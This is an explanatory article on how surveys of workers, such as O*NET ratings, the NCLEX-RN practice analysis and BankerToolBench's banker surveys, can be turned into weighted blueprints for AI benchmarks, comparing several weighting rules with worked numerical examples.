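# Using Surveys of Professionals to Decide Which AI Capabilities to Measure

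## What is an economic-value survey, and how can it guide AI evaluation?

An economic-value survey is a questionnaire in which workers in an occupation report which of their tasks are valuable, and how often or for how long they do them. The answers help to decide what goes into an AI benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmark designers now run such a survey before they write any test items, or use the results of one that a government has already run.

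Evaluators have to choose which AI capabilities to measure, because testing everything would take too much labour and money. Writing realistic tasks takes many hours of skilled work. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) puts the effort behind Terminal Bench, a test for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools), at thousands of hours for some hundreds of tasks. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) took more than 5,700 hours from 172 investment bankers to produce 100 tasks, or about 57 hours each. Grading takes more expert time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of work products from 44 occupations, experts compared AI deliverables with human ones. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each model went through nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model. Computing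 adds to the expense. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a cost of about $40,000 for running nine models once through nine agent benchmarks, and roughly $320,000 for eight runs of each.

Benchmark designers have often chosen test items for convenience. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. In 12.3% of them, all the items came from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0%, some did. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program checks an answer against a stored one.

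Those figures do not establish anyone's motive, but a field that scores answers by exact match will tend to leave out work such as a nurse's care plan, which has no single correct answer. The resulting mix of tests may not resemble the mix of work in the labour market. Tests that borrow existing material also inherit its quirks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

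### Tasks, capabilities and blueprints

Registered nurses record vital signs, change a treatment plan when a patient responds badly, and train students. Each of these is a task, a unit of work with a recognisable result. A capability is an ability that many tasks draw on. Changing a treatment plan requires planning, remembering what treatment the patient has already had, and some understanding of what the patient will tolerate. Teachers and bankers use the same capabilities in quite different tasks.

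Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use the example of a high jumper to explain the difference between capability and average performance. If we know that the athlete can clear two metres, we can predict failure at three. We can't make that prediction from an 85% success rate on past attempts unless we also know how high the bar was. Turning a list of valuable tasks into a list of capabilities worth measuring therefore takes a separate step.

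A blueprint is a plan that sets the share of a test for each type of task. If record-keeping gets a fifth of the total weight in a survey of nurses, the blueprint for a 100-item nursing benchmark includes 20 record-keeping items.

Prunty and colleagues' case for surveying nurses rather than AI researchers is that experts in a line of work are good at describing what it requires, though bad at forecasting how an opaque AI system will perform. They add that the demands of a job change far more slowly than AI models do, so a description of the work can stay accurate through several generations of models. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on people knowing their own work well enough to put numbers on it.

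### From ratings to a conclusion

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats drawing a conclusion from a test-taker's performance as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. Basing a benchmark on a survey adds steps to the start of the chain. For example, nurses rate tasks, designers turn the ratings into weights that set how many test items each task gets, and readers take the scores as evidence of how well an agent does valuable nursing work.

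The quality of the ratings depends on how well the nurses surveyed represent the nurses who do the work. A sample from hospital wards, for example, would miss school nurses. The list of tasks has to be complete, because nurses cannot rate a task that is not listed. Respondents must also be able to judge what they are asked to rate, whether that is minutes per shift or importance.

Designers who turn ratings into weights must make a different kind of assumption, that the ratings measure the sort of value they care about. A rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a quantity like four hours, so a task rated 4 doesn't obviously deserve twice as many test items as a task rated 2. If importance is multiplied by frequency, that is also the designers' choice and not the surveyed nurses'.

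Practical filters then limit which of the weighted tasks can become test items. *JobBench* (2026), a benchmark that starts from duties workers would like to hand over to AI, keeps only those that are "digitalizable, evaluable, and supportable". In nursing, a similar filter would remove passing instruments to surgeons and most bedside care. The remaining items might be a fair test of nursing paperwork, but the shares in the blueprint would no longer represent shares of nursing work. The items also have to resemble the tasks as nurses encounter them. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark, GDPval, falls short here because each prompt supplies the full context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Models did worse when the researchers reduced the context.

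Finally, the scoring has to check whatever made the task valuable, because a careful survey can't make up for a score that misses it. Hua and colleagues audited 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and found 13 in which an output could corrupt established data and still pass every test. In one, the agent had to upload a table of users. Six tests confirmed that the script ran and wrote a non-empty file to the right place, but none compared the rows with the original. The nursing equivalent would be a grader that confirms the agent filed a chart but doesn't check the blood pressure recorded on it.

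### Four meanings of "value"

"Value" can mean at least four things, and a blueprint depends on which one its designers mean. Time spent is how much of the working week a task takes up. Importance is a judgement of how much the task matters to doing the job properly. Criticality is the harm that follows if someone does the task badly. Money paid is what an employer or client gives for the work.

Measures of a task's value, such as time spent and criticality, can rank the same tasks very differently. A nurse may spend hours of a shift on records. Telling the physician how a patient is doing under anaesthesia takes moments, and many nurses never do it, yet a mistake there can kill the patient. Weighting a nursing benchmark by time would therefore fill it with record-keeping, whereas weighting by criticality would move the anaesthesia task towards the top. Researchers who study jobs have measured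 several kinds of value separately for decades. For instance, Manson, Levine and Brannick (2000), in *The Construct Validity of Task Inventory Ratings*, collected separate ratings of importance, criticality of error, difficulty to learn and time spent from workers and supervisors in two jobs.

The reliability of a task's dollar value depends largely on where the figure comes from. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the hours a task takes by the median hourly wage in the occupation. At a wage of $40, a three-hour task counts for $120 whether it produces a discharge plan or a form that nobody reads. Because the wage is constant within an occupation, this method ranks that occupation's tasks exactly as time does. It adds information only in comparisons across occupations, where a lawyer's hour counts for more than a nurse's.

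### How O*NET collects its task ratings

Many benchmark designers use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, instead of running their own survey. It contains task lists and ratings for around 900 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues, for example, weighted each occupation's tasks by O*NET's scores for relevance, importance and frequency to decide which occupations were mostly digital. Any quirks in those scores carry over into the benchmark.

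The scores come from people who do the job or know it closely. According to O*NET's statement of its statistical methods, the main method is to sample workplaces from a list of roughly 18 million and then sample up to 20 employees at each. Where an occupation is small, new or hard to find, survey staff instead recruit "occupation experts", who have at least a year in the occupation itself and five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, some of it within the past six months. The programme now relies more on experts because response rates among workplaces and employees are falling.

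Each sampled employee gets one of three questionnaires at random. The staff aim for 20 completed copies of each questionnaire per occupation but accept as few as 15. All three contain the same task questions, so an occupation surveyed through workplaces gets at least 45 sets of answers about its tasks. On five-point scales with 15 to 25 respondents, the 95% confidence interval typically extends 0.6 points either side of the mean. Task ratings pool about three times as many people, so their intervals should be narrower, but a difference of 0.1 points between two tasks is probably not meaningful.

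The U.S. Department of Labor's *O*NET State/Local/Tribal Governments* (2025) contains the questionnaire for registered nurses. It defines a task as "an action or set of actions performed together to accomplish an objective" and lists 29 of them, from keeping accurate records to delivering infants. For each task the nurse answers up to three questions.

| Scale | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
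| Relevance | "Is Task 1 relevant at all to performance of your current job?" | Yes or no; a "no" skips the other two questions |
| Frequency | "How often is Task 1 performed in your current job?" | (1) once per year or less; (2) more than once per year; (3) more than once per month; (4) more than once per week; (5) daily; (6) several times per day; (7) hourly or more often |
| Importance | "How important is Task 1 to performance of your current job?" | (1) not important; (2) somewhat important; (3) important; (4) very important; (5) extremely important |

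At the end, nurses can write in up to five tasks that the list lacks.

Of the four meanings of value, O*NET's task questions directly measure only importance. For time, they record how often a task is done but not how long it takes, so a two-minute task and a two-hour one can both be "daily". They don't cover how much harm a mistake would do or what anyone pays for the work. The steps of the frequency scale are also very uneven. Moving from "daily" to "several times per day" might mean three more repetitions a day, while moving from the first category to the second might mean one more a year. Averaging the category numbers therefore does not give an average number of repetitions.

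O*NET then sorts the tasks into "core" and "supplemental". According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, a task is core if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant and its mean importance is 3.0 or higher, and supplemental otherwise. A benchmark that draws only on core tasks can therefore leave out important specialist work. If fewer than 67% of nurses call administering anaesthetics relevant to their job, for example, the task is supplemental even if every nurse who does it rates it extremely important. O*NET also removes tasks that too few respondents call relevant. The minimum has been 25% since release 29.0, in August 2024, and was 10% before that, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

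O*NET updates its occupation data slowly, though the pace has recently picked up. Its *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* schedules new data from workers or experts for between 78 and 101 occupations a year from 2021 to 2025. At that pace, a full round takes about ten years. Release 31.0, in August 2026, added new task ratings for 205 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). The database now has worker or expert data for 912 occupations, but the updates since 2021 add up to fewer than 660. At least 250 occupations must therefore still carry data that O*NET published in August 2020 or earlier, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. If an occupation's daily work has changed since then, its ratings are partly out of date.

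O*NET has begun to use AI for parts of the database. In December 2025 it updated its data on work styles (personal traits that matter in a job) using AI and expert judgement. The new task ratings of August 2026 still came from workers and occupation experts. O*NET's *Task Ratings* file gives each rating's date, sample size and confidence interval, and flags those too imprecise to use safely, so a designer can check the ratings' age and precision before relying on them.

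## How do ratings of tasks become weights in a test?

Designers of professional licensing exams had to work out how to turn ratings of tasks into test weights long before designers of AI benchmarks did. According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook of the testing field, hundreds of thousands of people take exams for professional credentials each year, often in addition to meeting education and experience requirements. Someone who fails a licensing exam can't enter the occupation, so the body that sets the exam has to show that the questions test the work itself. *Systematic Item Writing and Test Construction* requires a systematic link between the test items and a well-defined description of what the occupation demands.

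That description usually comes from a job task analysis, a structured study in which practitioners rate a list of their occupation's tasks. Exam designers tend to call it a practice analysis when it serves a licensing exam. Such a study is the closest precedent for a survey-based AI benchmark, but licensing is meant to protect the public from incompetent practitioners, so exam designers care most about tasks where incompetence does harm. A benchmark designer interested in economic value may care more about hours or money.

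### From a task list to a nursing exam

Registered nurses in the United States have to pass the NCLEX-RN, an exam set by the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN). NCSBN has thousands of questions but can ask each candidate only a fraction of them. It explains that the practice analysis helps it choose a sample that supports conclusions about entry-level nursing as a whole.

NCSBN's *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025) began with a panel of ten registered nurses who were newly licensed or worked with nurses in their first year. NCSBN asked each panellist to get activity logs from at least four new nurses. The panel used these logs, job descriptions, performance evaluations and earlier lists to draw up 149 activities, sorted by the categories of the existing test plan. The panellists tried to write them at about the same level of detail. To keep the questionnaires short, NCSBN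 divided the list among six versions with 24 or 25 activities each.

NCSBN emailed the survey to 23,747 people who had recently passed the exam, and 4,471 replied. It excluded 574 of them for reasons such as working fewer than 20 hours a week, which left 3,897 nurses and a response rate of 16.5%. Roughly 600 to 700 nurses rated each activity. NCSBN also followed up with people who had not replied, and their ratings were similar except for the frequencies of a few activities.

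For each activity, nurses reported how many times they had performed it on their last day at work, from 0 to "5 times or more", or said that it never came up where they worked. They also rated its importance from 1 to 5, considering client safety and the threat of complications or distress. NCSBN's "importance" is therefore close to criticality. A third question asked, on a four-point scale, how relevant the activity was to clinical judgement. The average relevance and importance ratings correlate at 0.95, so the relevance question adds little information about which activities deserve more weight.

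The frequency scale stops at five times a day, so a nurse who washes her hands 60 times a day gives the same answer as one who washes them five times. Infection prevention averages 4.88, close to the maximum. NCSBN also has to decide how to count activities that many nurses never perform. Postpartum care is part of the work where 28.8% of new nurses are employed, and those nurses provide it 2.05 times a day on average. NCSBN counts all other new nurses as zero, which lowers the average to 0.59. The lower average suits an exam for a general licence, but a benchmark of maternity nursing would need the higher one.

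The survey also asked nurses how many hours they spent on each of eight categories of work. The average answers add up to about 42 hours for a 12.5-hour shift. NCSBN attributes this to nurses doing several things at once, such as teaching a patient while giving medication. It divides the hours for each category by the total for all eight, so that the shares add up to 100%.

These figures are one of several inputs to the exam's blueprint. Tillman (2025), writing as chair of NCSBN's exam committee, describes the process in *2026 NCLEX-RN and 2026 NCLEX-PN Test Plans*. The committee analyses the survey and drafts a test plan, nursing regulators comment on it, and it then goes to NCSBN's board and to a vote by its Delegate Assembly. Tillman bases the recommendations on the practice analysis, the judgement of expert panellists and the regulators' feedback. For 2026 the committee proposed keeping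 every percentage from the 2023 plan. There was little reason in the survey to change them, since no category's share of reported time had moved by more than 0.6 percentage points since 2021.

| Category | Share of reported time, 2024 | Share of exam items, 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Management of care | 15.1% | 15–21% |
| Safety and infection prevention and control | 12.2% | 10–16% |
| Health promotion and maintenance | 11.4% | 6–12% |
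| Psychosocial integrity | 11.2% | 6–12% |
| Basic care and comfort | 12.3% | 6–12% |
| Pharmacological and parenteral therapies | 12.1% | 13–19% |
| Reduction of risk potential | 11.8% | 9–15% |
| Physiological adaptation | 14.0% | 11–17% |

If the plan allotted items by reported time instead of by the midpoints of its ranges, about eight items in every hundred would move to another category. Drug treatment gets more of the exam than its share of nurses' time, and basic care and comfort gets less. One would expect this of an exam meant to prevent harm, because a wrong dose is usually more dangerous to a patient than a mistake in basic care.

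### Four ways to combine the ratings

A survey can produce several ratings for each task, which designers combine into a single composite weight for the test blueprint. A task's share of the test is its composite weight divided by the sum of all the composite weights. There are four common ways to combine the ratings.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Adding scaled ratings | weight = scaled frequency + scaled criticality, where scaled value = (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) |
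| Multiplying | weight = frequency × criticality |
| Estimating hours | weight = frequency × hours each time |
| Pairwise comparison | weight = *a* × scaled frequency + *b* × scaled criticality, where experts' comparisons of the criteria set *a* and *b* |

Adding a task's ratings for frequency and criticality lets a high rating on one scale make up for a low rating on the other. A nurse may never have to evacuate a ward, but evacuation could still get half the maximum weight because a mistake would be serious. Multiplying the ratings gives no weight to a task that nobody ever does, however critical it is.

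In a 1989 paper, Michael Kane and colleagues proposed weighting tasks in licensing exams by multiplying ratings of their criticality and frequency. Multiplication makes most sense when both numbers are actual amounts. If frequency is the number of times a task is done in a year and criticality is the harm from botching it once, their product is the harm at stake over the year. Similarly, multiplying frequency by duration gives the hours spent on the task over the year.

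Pairwise comparison addresses a different question, which is how much each criterion should count. The best-known version is the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Suppose a panel judges criticality to be three times as important as frequency and four times as important as duration, and frequency to be twice as important as duration. These answers don't quite agree, because three times two is six, not four. A standard way to reconcile them is to take the geometric mean of each criterion's comparisons, including the comparison with itself:

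- criticality: ∛(1 × 3 × 4) = 2.29
- frequency: ∛(⅓ × 1 × 2) = 0.87
- duration: ∛(¼ × ½ × 1) = 0.50

Dividing each measure's value by the sum of all three gives criticality 62% of the weight, frequency 24% and duration 14%. The method makes the panel's priorities explicit, but someone still has to put the three measures on comparable scales before adding them.

Test writers don't have to use a formula to set weights. Raymond and Grande (2019), in *A practical guide to test blueprinting*, recommend simpler methods for medical teachers who write their own exams. In the top-down method, a teacher divides 100% among the main categories and then, if necessary, among the subcategories. In the bottom-up method, the teacher decides how many questions each specific objective deserves, then usually has to cut some because the total exceeds the time available. The weights can reflect how often doctors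 use a piece of knowledge, how much later learning depends on it, or how much teaching time it gets. Raymond and Grande also suggest taking weights from national data on how common medical conditions and procedures are, which makes ratings unnecessary.

### One set of tasks, several blueprints

The rule for turning ratings into weights can reverse the order of the tasks. Lau and colleagues had to choose a rule when they turned bankers' answers into a mix of tasks for BankerToolBench. Suppose a survey of another occupation finds that workers do task A 250 times a year, at half an hour each time, task B 12 times a year, at 20 hours, and task C twice a year, at 60 hours. The annual totals are 125, 240 and 120 hours. Ranking the tasks by frequency gives the order A, B, C, ranking them by hours each time gives C, B, A, and ranking them by total hours gives B, A, C.

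| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency × duration | 26% | 49% | 25% |
| Add frequency and duration, each scaled from 0 to 1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| The same, with frequency counting twice as much as duration | 59% | 12% | 29% |
| Multiply frequency and duration, each scaled from 0 to 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Task B takes up almost as much time as the other two combined, yet it comes last when the designers add scaled measures. A is the most frequent and shortest task, and C is the longest and least frequent, so each scores 1 on one scale and 0 on the other, for a total of 1. B scores 0.04 for frequency, which is (12 − 2) ÷ (250 − 2), and 0.33 for duration. Its total is 0.37, because adding gives no credit for being both fairly frequent and fairly long.

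These shares can change which AI agent looks better. Suppose one agent succeeds on 90% of the A items, 30% of the B items and 60% of the C items, and a second agent succeeds on 60%, 80% and 50%. When the items are weighted by hours, the first agent scores 53% and the second 67%. With the added scales, the first scores 68% and the second 59%.

Raymond and Grande explain that a blueprint's weights set the number of questions in written exams, but are more likely to set the testing time in simulations and workplace assessments. For an AI benchmark with long tasks, 100 items chosen by the hours rule would include 49 B items and 25 C items, and an expert would need about 2,500 hours to do them all once. Designers could instead write the same number of items for each task and apply the weights when they average the scores. This would take much less work, but with few items, the average for a heavily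 weighted task would be less precise.

Scaling from 0 to 1 also makes every weight depend on which other tasks are on the list. Suppose the survey adds task D, which workers do 1,000 times a year for six minutes. A's 250 repetitions are now about a quarter of the maximum, so its total falls from 1 to 0.26. B, at 0.34, now ranks ahead of A, although neither task has changed. Under the hours rule, the ratio of A's weight to B's would stay the same whatever else was on the list.

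A task that is lowest on every scale gets a weight of exactly zero, however much work it involves. Take an occupation with three tasks that occupy workers for 100, 600 and 600 hours a year:

- E: 50 times a year, 2 hours each time
- F: 60 times a year, 10 hours each time
- G: 200 times a year, 3 hours each time

E accounts for 8% of the time, but it would not appear in the test because it is both the least frequent and the shortest of the three tasks. The formula subtracts the lowest value on the list from every value, so a score of zero means "lowest on this list", not "none". Designers can avoid this by dividing each value by the highest one instead, which gives E a share of 15%. This change doesn't help B in the earlier example, whose share stays at 16%. Multiplying scaled values makes the problem worse because a task then disappears if it is lowest on any one scale, which is why B gets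 the whole test in the last row of the table.

### Rating points are not quantities

The hours rule needs actual frequencies and durations, but many surveys collect only points on a scale. For example, a survey might score both from 1 to 5, with frequency running through once a year, a few times a year, monthly, weekly and daily, and duration through about half an hour, two hours, six hours, 20 hours and 60 hours. Task A scores 5 for frequency and 1 for duration, B scores 3 and 4, and C scores 2 and 5. Adding each task's two scores gives 6, 7 and 7, or shares of 30%, 35% and 35%, so B loses nearly all of the lead it had under the hours rule.

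The steps on these scales grow roughly geometrically, with each answer standing for about three to five times as much as the one before. Points on such a scale behave like logarithms. If each step multiplies the quantity by *k*, then

frequency points + duration points ≈ constant + log*ₖ*(frequency × duration).

Adding the points therefore ranks tasks roughly by their annual hours, but the weights differ less than the hours do. If each extra point represents four times as many hours, a task that takes 64 times as many hours as another gets only three more points, since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the first task totals 8 points and the second totals 5, the first would get 1.6 times as many test items.

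Multiplying the points gives 5, 12 and 10, or 19%, 44% and 37%. B's share is now close to its share of hours, but C's is much too high, and the product of two logarithms has no obvious meaning. The ranking also depends on how the designers number the answers, which is arbitrary. A task with 5 points for frequency and 1 for criticality has a product of 5, so it ranks above a task with 2 points on each scale, whose product is 4. If the designers number the same answers from 0 to 4, the products become 0 and 1, and the second task ranks higher. If they add the points instead, this renumbering changes the shares but not the order.

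A designer can at least convert frequency and duration points back into quantities before combining them, for example by replacing "daily" with 250 times a year and "monthly" with 12. "A few times a year" might become 4, which is double the true figure for C, and the shares would then be 21%, 40% and 40%. Wide answer categories lose information that no later calculation can recover, so it is better to ask for numbers if respondents can give them.

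Importance and criticality are harder to convert because "very important" has no natural unit. Some exam programmes fit a Rasch model, which uses the statistical pattern of answers to place the tasks on a common scale. The gap between "important" and "very important" then doesn't have to equal the gap between "very important" and "extremely important". The scale still has no true zero, so programmes need another rule to turn positions on it into percentages.

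### How much the rule changes a real test plan

NCSBN's published averages make it possible to try several rules on a real exam. The choice of rule greatly affects the weights of individual activities. Infection prevention averages 4.88 for frequency and 4.85 for importance, while care during pregnancy and labour averages 0.64 and 3.36. Adding the averages gives infection prevention 2.4 times as much weight, and multiplying them gives it 11 times as much. The rule can also change which activity gets more weight. Nurses rate reporting unsafe practice by colleagues as more important than using approved terminology in their records (4.59 against 4.35), but they use the terminology far more often, so multiplying gives it more than twice as much weight.

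The differences mostly average out when activities are grouped into categories. The first 73 activities on NCSBN's list fall, by subject, into the first four categories of the test plan. The table shows what each category's share of the items in those four would be if its weight were the sum of its activities' weights. The last column shows the midpoints of the actual plan, rescaled to these four categories.

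| Category | Activities | Importance only | Frequency + importance | Frequency × importance | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management of care | 25 | 34.8% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| Safety and infection prevention | 17 | 24.3% | 24.5% | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Health promotion | 16 | 20.6% | 19.3% | 17.0% | 18.4% |
| Psychosocial integrity | 15 | 20.3% | 20.2% | 19.5% | 18.4% |

Switching from adding to multiplying moves no category by more than 2.3 percentage points, which is less than the width of the ranges in the plan. Changing what the survey measures has a larger effect on this exam. Weights based on reported time would give management of care 30% of these items, compared with 36% to 38% under the two rules that combine frequency and importance.

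The rules agree so closely partly because nurses rate nearly every activity as important. Average importance ratings for the 149 activities range from 3.35 to 4.91, so the highest is only about 1.5 times the lowest. The highest average frequency is about eight times the lowest, so frequency accounts for most of the variation when designers multiply the two ratings. The choice of rule would matter much more for an AI benchmark with a handful of tasks whose raw frequencies differ a hundredfold, as it does for tasks A, B and C.

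The number of activities in a category affects its weight more than any of the formulas does. Management of care has 25 of the 73 activities, so it would get 34% of the items even without any ratings. A panel that splits one activity into two nearly doubles that activity's weight, because nurses are likely to rate each half about as important as the whole. NCSBN's instruction to keep activities at a similar level of detail limits this problem but can't remove it, because activities have no natural unit.

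Weights based on hours avoid this weakness because they don't depend on how the designer divides the work. If a designer splits task B into two stages of ten hours each, B still takes 240 hours a year and keeps 49% of the test. On the five-point scales, each stage would get 3 points for frequency and 3 for duration. Together the two stages would have 12 of the 25 points, and B's share would rise from 35% to 48% even though the work is the same.

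## How did a survey of bankers shape BankerToolBench?

BankerToolBench tests whether AI agents can do the analysis that investment banks give to their junior staff. These banks advise companies on buying, selling and merging businesses, and help them raise money by selling shares and bonds. Handshake AI released the benchmark in April 2026 with a co-author from McGill University, and *Work Agents* (2026) cites it as accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready for client*, Handshake AI places professionals in AI labs to help train and evaluate models, so it has a commercial interest in benchmarks that need experts. The benchmark is still a useful case because Lau and colleagues describe most of the steps from questionnaire to test.

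Lau and colleagues chose investment banking before they surveyed anyone. They chose it because the industry earned over $140 billion in fees in 2025, junior bankers often work 100-hour weeks, and a small error can endanger a very large deal. The surveys only helped them decide how to divide the benchmark among the kinds of work bankers do, which they call "workflows". They call each of the 100 test items a "task".

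In one task, the agent has to build a spreadsheet model of Raytheon buying General Dynamics, another defence company, to see whether the deal would raise Raytheon's earnings per share. The banker who wrote the task found a rise of 14.5%. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 15.2%, but one of its balance sheets didn't balance because the agent had left out $1.8 billion. It scored 54 out of 100.

### What Lau and colleagues asked bankers

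BankerToolBench drew its evidence from a value survey of 129 current and former bankers, one-hour interviews with eight bankers, and a job task analysis with 193 respondents. Adding the 172 bankers who produced the tasks gives the paper's headline total of 502.

In the value survey, bankers reported how much of a typical week they spent on each workflow and how mentally demanding it was. They spent more than half the week carrying out deals and preparing pitches to clients, and they rated this work as significantly more demanding than the rest. They also gave ten AI tools that they had used in banking an average rating of 3.12 out of 5, and only 10% of respondents thought current tools met their needs. The most common complaint, from 78%, was that the tools made too many errors, while 12% complained about cost.

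These answers describe time, difficulty and dissatisfaction with existing software, but none of them measures monetary value. A demanding workflow might be valuable because few people can do it, but it might also be demanding because the bank organises it badly.

The interviews addressed money more directly, since Lau and colleagues used them to learn which junior tasks most affect revenue and client results. They call the eight interviewees senior bankers, but their breakdown lists three analysts (the most junior rank), four associates (the next rank up) and one managing director. Five of the eight had two years' experience, and all eight worked on mergers. An analyst with two years in the job probably knows how long a financial model takes to build, but is less likely to know which work wins clients. Lau and colleagues say the interviews informed the blueprint but don't explain how.

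The numbers come from the job task analysis, a survey aimed at people who had worked full-time for more than a year at one of 15 highly reputable banks. About 87% of the respondents were analysts or associates, and 73% were former bankers, which may bias the answers. Each respondent saw a proposed list of workflows from five areas: financial modelling, valuation, client materials, process management, and diligence (checking a company's affairs before a deal). Each workflow came with five questions.

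| Question | Points on the scale | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 8 | Never | Almost every day |
| Duration, including revisions | 11 | Less than 15 minutes | More than a year |
| Consequence of an error for the deal or client | 5 | No risk | Severe risk |
| Specialised skill needed to do it accurately | 5 | No specialised skill | Expert-level skill |
| Specialised skill needed to do it quickly | 5 | No specialised skill | Expert-level skill |

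The survey presented the workflows in random order so that fatigue would not always affect answers about the same ones. Respondents could also add workflows missing from the list, but Lau and colleagues don't report what anyone added.

Respondents rated only workflows they had done themselves. This probably makes the duration ratings more accurate, but it complicates the frequency ratings. NCSBN records a frequency of zero for nurses who never do an activity, whereas bankers who have never done a workflow don't rate it. Unless the designers correct for this, specialist workflows will take up too much of a benchmark meant to represent junior bankers in general.

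### How the ratings became a blueprint

Lau and colleagues started with the workflows the value survey had identified as economically valuable. For each workflow, they averaged the frequency ratings and the duration ratings from the job task analysis, scaled both averages from 0 to 1, and added them. This follows the rule of adding scaled ratings, but uses duration instead of criticality. A workflow with a scaled frequency of 0.8 and a scaled duration of 0.4 would have a composite weight of 1.2. If all the weights added up to 12, it would get 10 of the 100 tasks.

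The first step may matter more than the arithmetic, because a workflow that isn't judged valuable enough gets no tasks, however often bankers do it. Lau and colleagues don't say what counted as valuable enough or which workflows they dropped. Bankers who spend just over half their week on deals and pitches could spend almost half on other work, and it isn't clear how much of that work the benchmark covers.

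It is also unclear whether the averages used points on the scales or estimates of actual times and frequencies. If they used points, the balance between frequency and duration would depend on how widely the ratings happened to spread rather than on a deliberate choice. Suppose the average ratings ran from 3 to 6 for frequency and from 3 to 9 for duration. An extra point of frequency would then add a third to a workflow's weight, twice as much as an extra point of duration.

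The weighting leaves out the consequence of an error and both skill ratings. Lau and colleagues don't explain why they collected these ratings and then left them out. Including the consequence of an error, as a licensing exam does, would have moved the benchmark towards workflows where mistakes threaten a deal. Readers can't calculate how far, because the paper doesn't give the average ratings.

Criticality affects the scoring within each task. Bankers wrote a marking guide for each task, with about 150 criteria on average, and gave each criterion 1, 3, 5 or 10 points according to its importance. For instance, an AI's work loses ten points for a balance sheet that doesn't balance, but might lose only one for a minor formatting fault. Workflows in which mistakes are especially dangerous don't get more weight, though, because the overall score is a plain average of the 100 task scores.

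Once they had a blueprint, Lau and colleagues gave each task writer a category that matched the writer's expertise. Writers based each task on work they had done at a bank, and at least three other bankers checked it. Many drafts failed this review. The designers say that the final mix of tasks closely follows the blueprint, but readers can't check this because the paper omits the workflows' average ratings, composite weights and target shares.

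### How the 100 tasks compare with the survey

Almost all the tasks fall into three of the five areas in the job task analysis.

| Area | In the proposed survey list? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Financial modelling and scenario analysis | Yes | 37 |
| Valuation | Yes | 30 |
| Client and marketing materials | Yes | 27 |
| Process and timeline management | Yes | 2 |
| Diligence and issue resolution | Yes | No category of its own |
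| Market analysis and investor engagement | Not as a separate area | 3 |
| Trading after a share or bond sale | Not as a separate area | 1 |

A finer breakdown divides the tasks into 26 kinds. The largest, with 18 tasks, is discounted cash flow analysis, which values a company by the cash it is expected to generate. Another 15 tasks involve models of leveraged buyouts (purchases made largely with borrowed money) and of companies' credit. Ten kinds have only one task each, including diligence calendars and the confidential information memorandum, a detailed document that describes a company to potential buyers.

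The weighting rule alone would rarely produce such a lopsided mix. A workflow's composite weight can't exceed 2, because each of its two scaled ratings is at most 1. If discounted cash flow analysis has 18 times the share of diligence calendars, the calendars' weight can't be much more than 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11. Bankers would have had to rate the calendars near the bottom for both frequency and duration. They would have had to rate the information memorandum just as low, which is surprising for such a long document. Discounted cash flow analysis may combine several workflows from the survey, since more than one kind of banker does it. Otherwise, something besides the ratings probably shaped the mix.

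Process management and diligence may have few tasks because they are hard to turn into test items. Every task has to end in files that a grader can mark, and 86 of the 100 call for a spreadsheet. These workflows include coordinating advisers, tracking buyers' questions and sending internal emails. This work depends on other people, and Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark tests individual pieces of work rather than teamwork. They don't say whether these workflows have so few tasks because bankers considered them less valuable, because they scored low for frequency and duration, or because they were hard to test. Only the third reason would make the small share a limitation of the benchmark rather than a finding about banking.

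The mix of tasks also matches bankers' specialisms more closely for some specialisms than for others. Lau and colleagues write that the proportions mirror "surveyed IB [investment banking] organizations". Assigning tasks by specialism could help correct for the rule that people rate only work they know. Some respondents chose more than one specialism, so the table's middle column rescales the answers to the four that the benchmark covers.

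| Specialism | Respondents who chose it | Rescaled share | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers and acquisitions | 58.0% | 57% | 62 |
| Leveraged finance (lending to companies with heavy debts) | 15.5% | 15% | 19 |
| Equity capital markets (selling shares) | 10.9% | 11% | 10 |
| Debt capital markets (selling bonds) | 16.6% | 16% | 6 |
| Mergers and leveraged finance together | – | – | 3 |

Debt capital markets has about ten fewer tasks than it would if tasks matched its share of survey respondents. Sampling chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 11% to 22%. The share is similar in the value survey, at 16.3%. Restructuring, which helps companies that can't pay their debts, accounts for another 5.2% of respondents in the job task analysis but has no tasks. "Organizations" might mean the banks' own staffing rather than the respondents,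 but the paper contains no staffing figures.

### How AI models scored

In April 2026, Lau and colleagues tested nine models with the same agent software, OpenCode. GPT-5.4 came first with 58.1 points out of 100, so it failed more than 40% of the weighted criteria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 29.4. An AI grader marked the files and agreed with the consensus of human graders on 88.2% of criteria, while two human graders agreed with each other on 84.6%.

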